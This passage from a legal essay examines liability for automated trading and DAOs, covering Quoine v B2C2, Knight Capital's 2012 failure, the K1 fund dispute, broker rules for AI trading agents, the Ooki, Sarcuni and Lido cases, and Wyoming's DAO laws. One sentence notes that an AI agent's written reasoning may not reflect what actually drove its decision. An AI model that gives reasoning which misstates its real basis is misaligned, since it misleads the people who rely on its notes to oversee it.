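Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the common law defence failed, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought any reasonable trader who knew the actual circumstances would have concluded that only a serious error could explain the trades, and that B2C2's email showed it had seen this too. Judges usually consider the state of the market when deciding whether someone knew of a mistake, and Mance saw no reason to ignore it just because the parties had used computers.

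Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind, because the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He thought it mattered more that Quoine could reverse the trades without harming B2C2 or any third party.

The majority replied that the parties had chosen a way of trading that let nobody review the terms before a contract was made, and that courts should not add such a review afterwards. Quoine could also have reserved a contractual right to cancel abnormal trades, as other exchanges did and as Quoine itself did in September 2017. Mance answered that the law of mistake often helps people who could have protected themselves.

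Mance has the better argument on these facts, since nobody involved believed that ether was worth 10 bitcoin. His test would be harder to apply to less extreme prices. Pulsar's forced purchases that night also included ether at 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the usual rate, and at 0.07, less than twice the usual rate. The first looks like an obvious error, but the second might not. Traders need to know quickly which trades will stand, because their software may already be making other trades that depend on them. An exchange can provide that certainty better than a court by publishing a rule that cancels trades outside a fixed price range. Mance's test is most useful where there is no such rule.

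American law is somewhat closer to his view. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a mistake about a basic assumption can be enough to set a contract aside even if it does not concern a term. The other party need not have known of the mistake if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. But this does not help a party that bore the risk of the mistake, and B2C2 could have argued that the word "irreversible" put that risk on the other traders.

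### Who bore the loss

Quoine bore the loss because it had broken its promise not to reverse trades. The court left the amount of damages to be decided later. Thorley had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because bitcoin's price had risen so much that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Quoine might still have lost money if it had left the trades in place. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a customer's balance on the exchange was like a bank deposit, a debt that Quoine owed to the customer. Quoine would therefore have owed B2C2 the 3,092.5 bitcoin and had to recover them from Pulsar and Tomita, who might have been unable to pay or might have had claims of their own against Quoine. The court also rejected B2C2's argument that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, so B2C2 was an ordinary creditor. A trust would generally have protected the coins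 from Quoine's other creditors if Quoine became insolvent.

The result put the loss on the company that could most easily have prevented it. Judge Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court listed seven precautions that Quoine had failed to take, including updating the passwords, limiting the price of forced purchases and checking that customers had enough money. But Quoine's liability rested on its promise rather than its carelessness, so it would still have been bound if a hacker had disabled the Quoter program despite excellent security.

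### A program that learns

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They also took this to mean that the program did only what its programmer had laid down. But a program can have one of these properties without the other. A trained neural network with its random choices switched off can always give the same output for the same input, even though nobody wrote rules for its behaviour or can reliably predict it. A program that chooses at random between two prices is not deterministic, but its programmer knows both prices. The majority's reasoning depends on the programmer having decided what the program would do, rather than on determinism.

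Suppose B2C2 had instead used a system trained on years of market data to make as much money as possible. The system learned to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether whenever an exchange ran out of orders, because borrowers' automatic purchases would then go through at any price. Nobody at B2C2 chose that price or noticed what the system had learned. On 19 April, the system made the same trades.

There would probably still be a contract if the program were a learning system. Neither section 14 nor the reasoning about ticket machines requires anyone to have foreseen the terms. But the majority said the parties had accepted whatever their programs did within their "programmed parameters", so the owner of a learning system might argue that a bizarre trade fell outside those parameters. That argument should fail against a trader who could not have known about the limits, just as Edison's company could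 not rely on a secret restriction on its agent's authority.

With a learning system, it would be harder to say whether there had been a mistake about a term. In *Quoine*, the majority pointed out that both programs had worked as intended. If a learning system bought ether at 10 bitcoin because of an odd effect of its training, its owner might never have set a rule for judging the purchase. A court could treat the purchase as an error, or as a risk that the owner took by using the system. The second view is more consistent with *Quoine*, in which the borrowers had to accept the results of automatic buying.

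The test of knowledge would not work here. Boonen chose the 10-bitcoin price, so the court could ask him why. In the new example, the price came from the training data and the goal of making money, and the engineer who trained the system might work for another company and know nothing about ether. That engineer would not have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, or have been trying to exploit anyone, so the defence would fail however systematically the software profited from other people's errors. Low and Mik, two legal scholars who criticised the trial judgment, had warned against rules that would make algorithmic traders immune from the law of mistake. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of future mistakes. The majority answered that a programmer can foresee a type of mistake without foreseeing its details, but this helps only if the programmer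 can also foresee how the program will behave.

The majority's test would still be useful in one respect, because it also considers what the person running the program learned before the contract was made. If B2C2's founders saw on Monday that their profits came from other traders' malfunctions and left the system running until Friday, a court could count that knowledge against them when judging Friday's trades. They could avoid this by not looking closely at the source of their profits, unless it was so obvious that a court would call their failure to look wilful blindness.

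Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on the programmer. It could give the wrong result if a system set an unusual price for a good reason that human traders could not see, but such a reason is hard to imagine for a price 250 times the market rate.

A court could also treat information in the system as the company's own knowledge. Thorley left this possibility open when he said the law would need to develop for an AI that might have "a mind of its own". Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. If B2C2's agent had written that the exchange's price feed seemed to be broken and that it should therefore raise its price, a judge might treat the note like a memo from a human trader. Such notes would be imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its decision. Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company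 Act would instead use a presumption about what an AI agent knows.

### Proposals for new rules

The majority thought existing law could deal with *Quoine*, but that legislators might eventually have to redesign the law. In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law published a model law on automated contracting, which attributes a system's actions to the party that uses it, whether or not the system is deterministic. When a system does something its user could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on that action if they knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

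Applying this rule to *Quoine* could lead to the same disagreement. Pulsar could not reasonably have expected to buy ether at 250 times its usual price. B2C2 did not know this when the trades took place, but it knew by the time it demanded the bitcoin. The result would depend on which moment counts, so legislators who adopt the rule should specify it.

Courts could also extend Gervais and Nay's factors for intention to questions of knowledge, but for contracts a simpler objective test like Mance's seems preferable. Setting aside a mistaken trade does not punish anyone. B2C2 would have got its ether back and lost only a profit it had never expected to make. The objection that Ayres and Balkin's objective standards treat carelessness as dishonesty therefore has little force here.

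## Trading losses from faulty or opaque software: Knight Capital and the K1 fund dispute

Quoine could at least argue that the other side knew something had gone wrong. Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had no such argument when its software made millions of unwanted trades on the morning of 1 August 2012, because the prices were fairly ordinary and the people on the other side noticed nothing odd. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. American regulators already required brokers to keep controls that would stop such orders, but such a rule does little for an investor whose software stays within its limits and still loses money. That happened in 2018 to a Hong Kong investor who had entrusted $2.5 billion to an AI system called K1, and the lawsuit centred on what the seller had told him.

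### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Some of it passed through SMARS, a program that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to choices Knight had made years earlier. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

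In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme opening on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

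Knight had a chance to catch the mistake. From about 8.01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened at 9.30, the old code processed 212 parent orders and sent out millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While the router was still running, engineers trying to find the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

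Knight bore the loss, which came to about 7% of those positions. Some share prices had moved by more than 10%, far less than the 250-fold error in *Quoine*, so the trades would probably have stood even under Lord Mance's more generous test of mistake. Other investors trading the same shares got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Within a year, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, Getco.

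### A duty to be able to stop the software

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

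Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in under a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit.

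The power to override software is much less useful if nobody has decided beforehand when to use it. Knight could have disconnected its router at any time, but its staff did not know what was causing the trades and had no guidance on when to take a malfunctioning system off the market.

The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a breach. The reviews behind the certificate had a more serious weakness. Knight's first assessment had mostly listed its controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive honestly believed that the firm complied, as did the eight senior employees who had signed off on the reviews.

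In the cases discussed so far, courts asked who should pay for a past loss, but a broker can break the Market Access Rule without anyone losing anything. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since July 2011, more than a year before the bad trades. It did not need to prove that anyone at Knight knew about the old code, which avoided the difficulty in *Quoine* of finding a human whose knowledge could decide the case. The SEC called the breach "willful", but in securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

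The rule does not compensate anyone, though. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a $12 million penalty to the US Treasury and agreed to hire an independent consultant. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, but Knight's history suggests that even a firm trading at its own risk needs the rule. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

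Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading in the European Union, explicitly requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act would extend this idea to a whole business by creating a power to suspend an AI-managed company.

### What K1's investor was told

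In March 2017 Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris managed investments, had lunch in Dubai with Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire. Costa described a fund managed by an AI system, K1, which would search news and social media for signs of investors' mood and use them to predict American share prices. Li wrote to Costa that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing", according to a Bloomberg article that the Dukakis Institute republished as *Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. He eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of his own money and leverage from Citigroup. His company, VWM, wanted no human intervention in the trading, to remove emotion and bias, according to *AI-powered investments* (2019), an account by the law firm Simmons & Simmons based on the court filings.

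K1 began trading in December 2017. On the morning of 14 February 2018 it ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index, a bet that the index would rise. The index fell after inflation was higher than expected. At a loss of 1.4%, a stop-loss (an instruction to sell automatically at a preset level) closed the position, and the account lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Unlike Knight, Li had an automatic stop that worked, but his lawyers complained that its level was "crude and inappropriate".

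VWM told Tyndaris to suspend trading. Tyndaris then sued VWM in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that it had invested because of misrepresentations about what K1 could do.

The main dispute was over the stop-loss. Li said he had been told that K1 would use its "deep-learning capability" to set it each day. Costa said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, told Bloomberg that the system was not designed to set stop-losses. He said it only produced signals about market sentiment, and Tyndaris decided how to use them. If Mattes and Costa were right, a human chose the level that turned a temporary fall into a $20.5 million loss, and K1 had less practical control than its description as a robot fund manager suggested.

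Li also said he had expected K1 to trade at the best moments of the day, but it made at most one trade a day, in the morning. Costa's lawyers answered that he had described trading on several signals as a future goal. Li's lawyers also alleged that Costa had said K1's builders included people who had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes said none of his advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One adviser, who had developed a Soviet chess program, told Bloomberg he had given general advice but had not worked on K1.

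The claim over the sales pitch did not require anyone to explain why K1 predicted that the market would rise on 14 February. This is a great advantage, because even a system's developers may be unable to say why it made a particular trade, whereas a court can read emails and question the people who were at the lunch. English law also helps the buyer. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, once a buyer proves that a false statement led it into the contract and caused a loss, the seller must show that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller that does not understand its own system may struggle to do so, which means opacity could hurt the seller more in a case like this, although it usually makes things harder for the person suing.

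The court would also have had to consider whether Tyndaris had used K1 as a prudent professional manager would, and how much human intervention was appropriate. This argument was more awkward for VWM because it had asked for a fund without human intervention, so a manager who overrode K1 might have been accused of breaking the agreement. Simmons & Simmons expected that some future defendant would argue that an AI system's independent decision broke the chain of causation ("the computer did it"), but doubted that this would persuade a court. California has since banned a version of that defence.

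The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court ruled on these issues. The case shows how good lawyers would frame such a claim, but it sets no precedent on whether the claim would succeed. While the case was pending, Karishma Paroha, a product liability lawyer, asked what would happen when the seller was not human either, a question the ruling against Air Canada later partly answered.

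### Customers who bring their own AI agents

By 2026, ordinary investors could let AI agents trade for them. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the broker Robinhood began letting customers hand their accounts to an AI agent less than a month before seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC on 23 June. Their letter (Foster and Sherman, 2026) describes disclaimers in which brokers state that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and warn that an agent may misinterpret instructions or behave unexpectedly. Such warnings would have made VWM's claim much harder. A customer who has been told that a system may behave unexpectedly can hardly complain of being misled about its reliability, unless the agent's developer made bolder promises elsewhere.

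The letter requested answers by 31 July on whether a customer's use of someone else's AI agent reduces the broker's duties, and what liability the developer bears. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, reports finding no public reply by 13 August.

The Market Access Rule already settles part of the first question. It covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's market access, so the broker must check each order it sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. A disclaimer to the customer does not remove this duty. The check also suits opaque systems, because it applies to the order and does not require understanding the reasoning behind it.

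The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, still supervises compliance with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises brokers that relied on vendors' tools without understanding them, or let a trading venue set their financial limits. By the same logic, a broker that let an AI agent change its own limits could not claim exclusive control over them.

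FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a section on the Market Access Rule and a new one on generative AI, which discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to the consultancy iason, FINRA advises brokers exploring AI agents to consider whether they need extra controls, such as restricting what an agent can access and tracking what it does. This is softer than the Market Access Rule, which brokers must obey. A year later, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 7 December 2026) reported that FINRA wanted brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027.

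These controls mainly protect brokers and markets from orders that are too large or plainly wrong, and do not protect customers from bad investments. Suppose a retired teacher lets an AI agent trade her savings of $40,000. The agent acts on a false rumour from social media and puts all the money into one company, whose shares then halve in value. She had enough money for the order and the price was normal, so the broker's controls would not have blocked it. Because the broker had warned her and the developer had promised nothing about returns, she would probably bear the $20,000 loss herself. A cap on how much the agent could put into one company would have reduced the loss. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended such limits.

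## DAOs without a legal entity: Ooki and Lido

In the earlier disputes, claimants could sue a registered company, but some businesses have no company behind them. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers. The people who hold its digital tokens usually govern it by voting. Many DAOs have never registered as a legal entity, so they have no official address, no directors and no limited liability. Claimants in California have argued that such a DAO is a group of people in business together. Judges have let those claims go ahead, and some token holders may have to pay their DAO's debts personally.

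### How a DAO takes a decision

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service, and one of its members wants it to spend $300,000 on a security audit. She describes the idea on the DAO's online forum, where others argue about the price, and then runs an informal poll. If enough people support it, she submits a formal proposal that includes the code for the payment. Token holders vote on it, usually with one vote per token. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically, counts the votes. If the proposal passes, the contract releases the money without needing a treasurer's signature, often after a delay of a few days.

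Only the vote count and the payment are automatic. People wrote the smart contract, proposed the audit and decided how to vote, and someone still has to hire the auditors and read their findings. Many smart contracts also have administrator keys, which work like passwords and let whoever holds them change the code or move the funds. A keyholder may have more practical control than all the voters combined.

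The best-known early example was called The DAO. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, from thousands of investors who were to vote on which projects to fund. They could vote only on proposals approved by "curators" picked by the company that wrote the code. In June an attacker used a flaw in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether from the fund. The code had permitted the withdrawal, so anyone who believed that the code should always decide had to accept it. Most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain instead switched to a new version of its software that let investors recover their money.

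In July 2017 the SEC published a report concluding that The DAO's tokens were securities and that The DAO should have registered their sale. The agency brought no charges, but warned that automating an organisation's functions does not take it outside securities law. It also thought the investors had little real control, because curators filtered the proposals and thousands of people using pseudonyms could not easily organise. This lack of control would have made it hard to call them all partners, since partners normally have a say in running the business.

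### Ooki: serving papers through a chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX LLC, which ran a program for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 they transferred the program and its administrator keys to a DAO, first called bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

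The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, disagreed. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its founders, who had to pay $250,000, according to Blockworks, a crypto news site. On the same day it sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform without the required customer identity checks. The CFTC treated Ooki as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who join together for a common purpose without forming a company. It considered the token holders who had voted to be the association's members.

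The CFTC had to deliver the lawsuit papers to Ooki but could find nobody authorised to accept them. It sent them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them on Ooki's forum, where someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next. Judge William Orrick then approved this method. Four outside groups objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which were later defendants in the Lido case. At a hearing, the CFTC said that Bean and Kistner held tokens. Orrick then ordered the agency to serve at least one token holder as well, and specified the two founders, according to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023).

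The objectors also argued that Ooki was a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Judge Orrick answered that the CFTC was suing over how people had used the keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the keys to control the program, and it could sue the DAO for doing the same. California law lets an unincorporated association be sued in its own name, and Orrick found that the CFTC had alleged enough to show that Ooki was one. He did not yet decide whether Ooki had broken the law.

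Nobody appeared in court to argue that question for Ooki. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who did would have shown themselves to be a member, and might then have been personally liable. In June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, called it a "sweeping victory". The judgment imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned Ooki from trading and registration, and required the companies hosting its website to take it down.

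The victory was weaker as a precedent because in a default judgment the judge generally accepts the claimant's account of the facts without hearing the other side. The judgment also named only the DAO, so the CFTC could not simply demand payment from a token holder. The order about the website was probably the easiest part to enforce, since web hosts are companies that a regulator can locate. But the program stays on the blockchain after the website is taken down, and people with enough technical skill can still use it directly.

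### Sarcuni v bZx: token holders as partners

Some of the same DAO's users had already tried to make its token holders directly liable after a theft. The DAO's voters formally controlled it, but one developer's computer held a private key that could move all the users' funds on two of the three blockchains the program ran on. On 5 November 2021, a few months after the founders gave up control, a hacker emailed that developer an infected Word document, obtained the key and took about $55 million.

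The DAO voted for a compensation plan that, according to the users' complaint, would have taken thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users, who together had lost $1.7 million, sued for negligence. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership of all its token holders, each liable for the whole loss. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let much of the case proceed.

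People can form a partnership without meaning to, so California courts look at whether they share profits and losses, can take part in managing the business, and have contributed money, property or work. The token holders could propose and vote on what the DAO did, and could vote to pay themselves from its treasury. The defendants objected that these rights covered only a narrow set of decisions, but Burns replied that a partner need not control the whole business. The defendants also argued that making every token holder liable without limit would radically expand partnership law. Burns pointed out that the founders could have registered an LLC but chose a structure meant to keep regulators away.

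California courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, but Burns found that the DAO had a special relationship with its users. It had invited them to deposit money, assured them it was safe, and been hacked three times the year before. He also refused to apply terms of use that users could find only by scrolling to the bottom of a web page. Quoine lost its argument about a risk statement for a similar reason.

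Burns dismissed the claims against bZeroX and another of the founders' companies because nobody alleged that either held tokens or helped to run the DAO. He also dismissed Bean, because the complaint did not show that Bean had enough connection to California. Kistner stayed in the case. So did two investment companies that denied ever having held the tokens, because Burns could not resolve that factual dispute so early.

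If every token holder is a partner, a user who lost $50,000 in the theft and owned ten dollars' worth of tokens would be liable to the other victims. The defendants argued that the nineteen users might be partners too. Burns answered only that the complaint was unclear about whether they had held tokens. The claimant against Lido proposed a narrower definition of a partner that would avoid this result.

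### Lido: which investors were partners

Lido helps people earn rewards from ether. Ethereum pays people who help confirm its transactions, but they must deposit at least 32 ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools smaller amounts and passes them to operators who do the technical work. Users get 90% of the rewards, and the operators and Lido get 5% each. Holders of Lido's LDO token vote on who the operators are. According to the complaint, Lido was managing more than $30 billion of ether and employed more than 70 people.

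Lido's three founders created a billion tokens in 2020, put 36% in the treasury, and gave the rest to themselves and early investors. Paradigm later bought 100 million tokens. Andreessen Horowitz spent $70 million on tokens, and Dragonfly spent $25 million. Robot Ventures, a smaller investor, took part in a sale of 30 million tokens.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens on a public exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June, according to his *Amended Complaint, Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). He sued Lido for selling unregistered securities, and the four investment firms as its partners. Lido did not respond, so the court authorised another way of serving Lido, and Samuels's lawyers posted the *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on its forum. CoinGape reported that token holders then began voting on whom to appoint to respond. A company called Dolphin CL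 appeared in court and argued that Lido could not be sued because it was only software. The company called the token holders' votes mere "polls".

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument and let the case continue against Lido and three of the four investors. Like Burns, he was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he has not found that Lido is a partnership or that any of the investors belongs to it.

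The investors said that Lido did not work like a partnership. For example, anyone can buy LDO, whereas a new partner normally needs every existing partner's consent. Chhabria replied that partners can change such rules by agreement, even if the agreement is unwritten or implied by their conduct. The founders had built Lido so that people could join by buying tokens, which suggested that they had agreed to admit partners this way. He also said that the partners did not need an explicit agreement to share profits, because California courts treat profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership but do not require it.

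Samuels argued that the only token holders who were partners were those who could meaningfully take part in running the business, which in practice meant the large holders. Two of the firms answered that no investor had ultimate control over Lido. Chhabria held that this was the wrong test, because the partnership as a whole must control the business, while each partner needs only a right to take part in managing it with the others.

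Chhabria thought the complaint easily met this test for two of the firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Paradigm had allegedly guided Lido's development and contributed research and code. Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance and had given its opinion at least once, and its $70 million purchase suggested that it could have real influence. Dragonfly was a closer call. It had voted its tokens in favour of selling itself more tokens, and had said it looked forward to being more active in governance. Robot Ventures had bought tokens and praised Lido, and Lido had praised its expertise, but the complaint did not allege that it had done or said anything about how Lido should be run. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, but said Samuels could try to revive it if evidence of an active role emerged.

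Samuels had not bought his tokens from Lido, but American securities law also allows a buyer to sue someone who solicited the purchase. Chhabria found it enough, for now, for Samuels to allege that Lido had worked to get LDO listed on exchanges and had advertised the listings on social media.

The later rulings have been about where the case should be heard. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court decided the defendants had waived any right to private arbitration by litigating for so long. The following month the Ninth Circuit (2025) reached the same conclusion about Andreessen Horowitz, which had been litigating a similar case over another DAO for twenty months. Arbitration is usually confidential, so these decisions make it more likely that a court will eventually rule in public on whether a DAO's investors are its partners,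 although defendants have good reason to settle first.

### Collecting a $10 million judgment

Suppose an unregistered DAO carelessly loses its users' money, and a California court orders it to pay them $10 million. Its treasury holds $2 million. The users have identified three partners and sued them too: an American investment fund with 20% of the tokens and ample money, a founder living abroad with 15% and $3 million of her own, and a developer with 5% and $500,000. The remaining 60% belongs to people nobody can identify.

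California generally requires the users to try to collect from the partnership's own assets before they take a partner's property. This can be difficult when the treasury is on a blockchain. A court could order a bank to hand over a company's deposits, but the money in a DAO's treasury may not move unless token holders vote to release it. If the token holders refuse, the users can go back to the court and ask to collect from the partners instead.

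If the token holders release the $2 million, each of the three partners still owes the users the other $8 million in full. The users will try to collect it from the fund, the only partner able to pay, and they do not have to show that the fund was more to blame than anyone else.

The fund can ask its partners to contribute. If there are only three partners and they share losses in proportion to their tokens, the fund should bear $4 million, the founder $3 million and the developer $1 million. The developer has only $500,000, so the fund can recover at most $3.5 million, and only if it can reach the founder's money abroad. The fund therefore loses at least $4.5 million, and the founder and the developer lose everything they have.

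The fund might prefer every token holder to count as a partner, because its own share would fall to 20% of the $8 million, or $1.6 million. But it would then have to collect $4.8 million from anonymous holders it cannot find, so the loss would fall on the partners who can be identified and have money.

The date the fund bought its tokens could matter more. A new partner is not personally liable for what the partnership owed before they joined. If the fund had bought its tokens a week after the loss, the users could collect at most $5.5 million: the treasury, the founder's $3 million and the developer's $500,000.

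If the DAO had registered as an LLC, which Wyoming has allowed since 2021, the users would normally get only the $2 million. After the Lido ruling, Duane Morris' *The DAO Liability* (2024) predicted that DAO participants would look for "legal wrappers" of this kind. That would be sensible for the participants, but the users would bear the remaining $8 million loss.

### Can a forum post make someone liable?

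Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, warned after the Lido ruling that even posting in a forum could make DAO members liable for one another's actions. The warning spread widely, but the text of the ruling gives it little support.

The closest fact in the ruling is that Jennings's own firm had expressed an opinion about what Lido should focus on. Chhabria mentioned this together with the firm's promise to take part in governance and its $70 million of tokens, and he did not suggest that the opinion alone would have been enough. Some of the defendants argued that Samuels was a partner too because he held tokens, though Paradigm had bought about 750,000 times as many. Chhabria saw no reason to treat Samuels as one.

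The ruling leaves a risk for small holders who vote. Chhabria said that evidence might show the partnership was narrower than Samuels claimed, perhaps only the founders, or broader, perhaps everyone who had voted or even everyone who held LDO, so nobody with a few hundred tokens can be sure of being outside it. But all these possibilities depend on holding or voting tokens, and a person who only posts on the forum does neither. *Sarcuni* is more alarming for ordinary investors, because Burns accepted a theory under which holding tokens was enough to make someone a partner, even if they had never posted or voted.

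Neither decision binds other judges. As DL News reported, the Lido ruling means only that the case can proceed. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* warns that people who actively take part in governance may be personally liable, which is more accurate than Jennings's warning.

Even this narrower risk creates a bad incentive. Robot Ventures got out of the case because nobody could point to anything it had done to run Lido. Large investors who read the ruling may decide to buy tokens and never vote, although they are often the people best placed to notice that a DAO's security is poor. Not voting might not protect them under Samuels's theory, because he would count anyone able to take part, whether or not they do.

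### When "the code decides" is a defence

The argument that a DAO is just software failed in both the Ooki and Lido cases because the claimants could point to people making decisions. Ooki's token holders controlled the keys. Lido allegedly had a treasury and employees, and chose by vote who would do its work. Dolphin replied that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, an argument Chhabria called circular. Dolphin also said that anyone could copy Lido's code and run their own version, which was true but irrelevant because Samuels was suing the people who ran Lido itself. Chhabria remarked that the investment firms did not "have the audacity" to argue that Lido was only software.

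These rulings fit the usual view that software is a tool, because the courts looked for the people using it. The same view can protect someone who only wrote the software. In *Risley v Universal Navigation*, people who had bought fraudulent tokens on a decentralised exchange sued the exchange's developers and investors. A federal appeals court ruled against the buyers in February 2025. Donoho explains that such cases depend on whether the operator handles the trades itself or only develops code that lets others trade. Chhabria had distinguished the trial court's decision in *Risley* on similar grounds, reasoning that those buyers were in effect suing a stock exchange over another company's fraud, while Samuels was suing the organisation that had issued his tokens.

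Courts may treat a program differently if nobody can change it. Eight days after the Lido ruling, a federal appeals court decided *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury*, about a service called Tornado Cash that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The court held that the Treasury could not use sanctions law to block the service's unchangeable smart contracts, because nobody owned or controlled them, so they were not property. The case was not about compensation, but someone defending a DAO without keys or voters would cite it.

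None of these decisions settles what happens when a business runs on a blockchain and no humans vote. Suppose two founders release a lending program and let AI agents set its interest rates and spend its treasury. The agents cannot be partners, because a partnership consists of persons. If the founders hold tokens and have told their agents how to vote, a court would probably treat the votes as the founders' own, just as the Singapore judges treated the trades made by B2C2's trading software as B2C2's. If the founders never vote but collect the program's fees and could replace the agents, they still look like co-owners of a business.

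The hard case is a program whose founders have destroyed the keys, hold no tokens and receive no money. They no longer own or manage anything, so it would be difficult to call them partners in what the program does next. A user who lost money could sue them for designing or releasing the program carelessly, but would have to prove carelessness, perhaps years later and after the agents had changed how the business worked. The user could not rely on the partnership rule that made *Sarcuni* and *Lido* threatening to investors, under which a partner is liable for the group's wrongs even if the partner did nothing wrong.

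## Wyoming's statutes for software-managed organisations

A DAO's members can avoid being treated as partners by giving the DAO a recognised legal form. Wyoming has created two for this purpose. In 2021 it introduced an LLC that software can help to manage, and in 2024 it added a nonprofit association that does not have to register. Both forms generally protect members from the DAO's debts, but only the LLC law requires a human to stay in control.

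### What "algorithmically managed" meant

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021), which took effect in July 2021, treats a DAO as a Wyoming LLC with some extra rules. The company needs an agent in Wyoming who can accept legal papers, at least one member, and a name that includes "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC". Founders could originally choose between two types of management in the articles of organization, the document that creates an LLC. In a "member managed" DAO, the members had the power to run it. In an "algorithmically managed" DAO, the smart contract had that power unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise.

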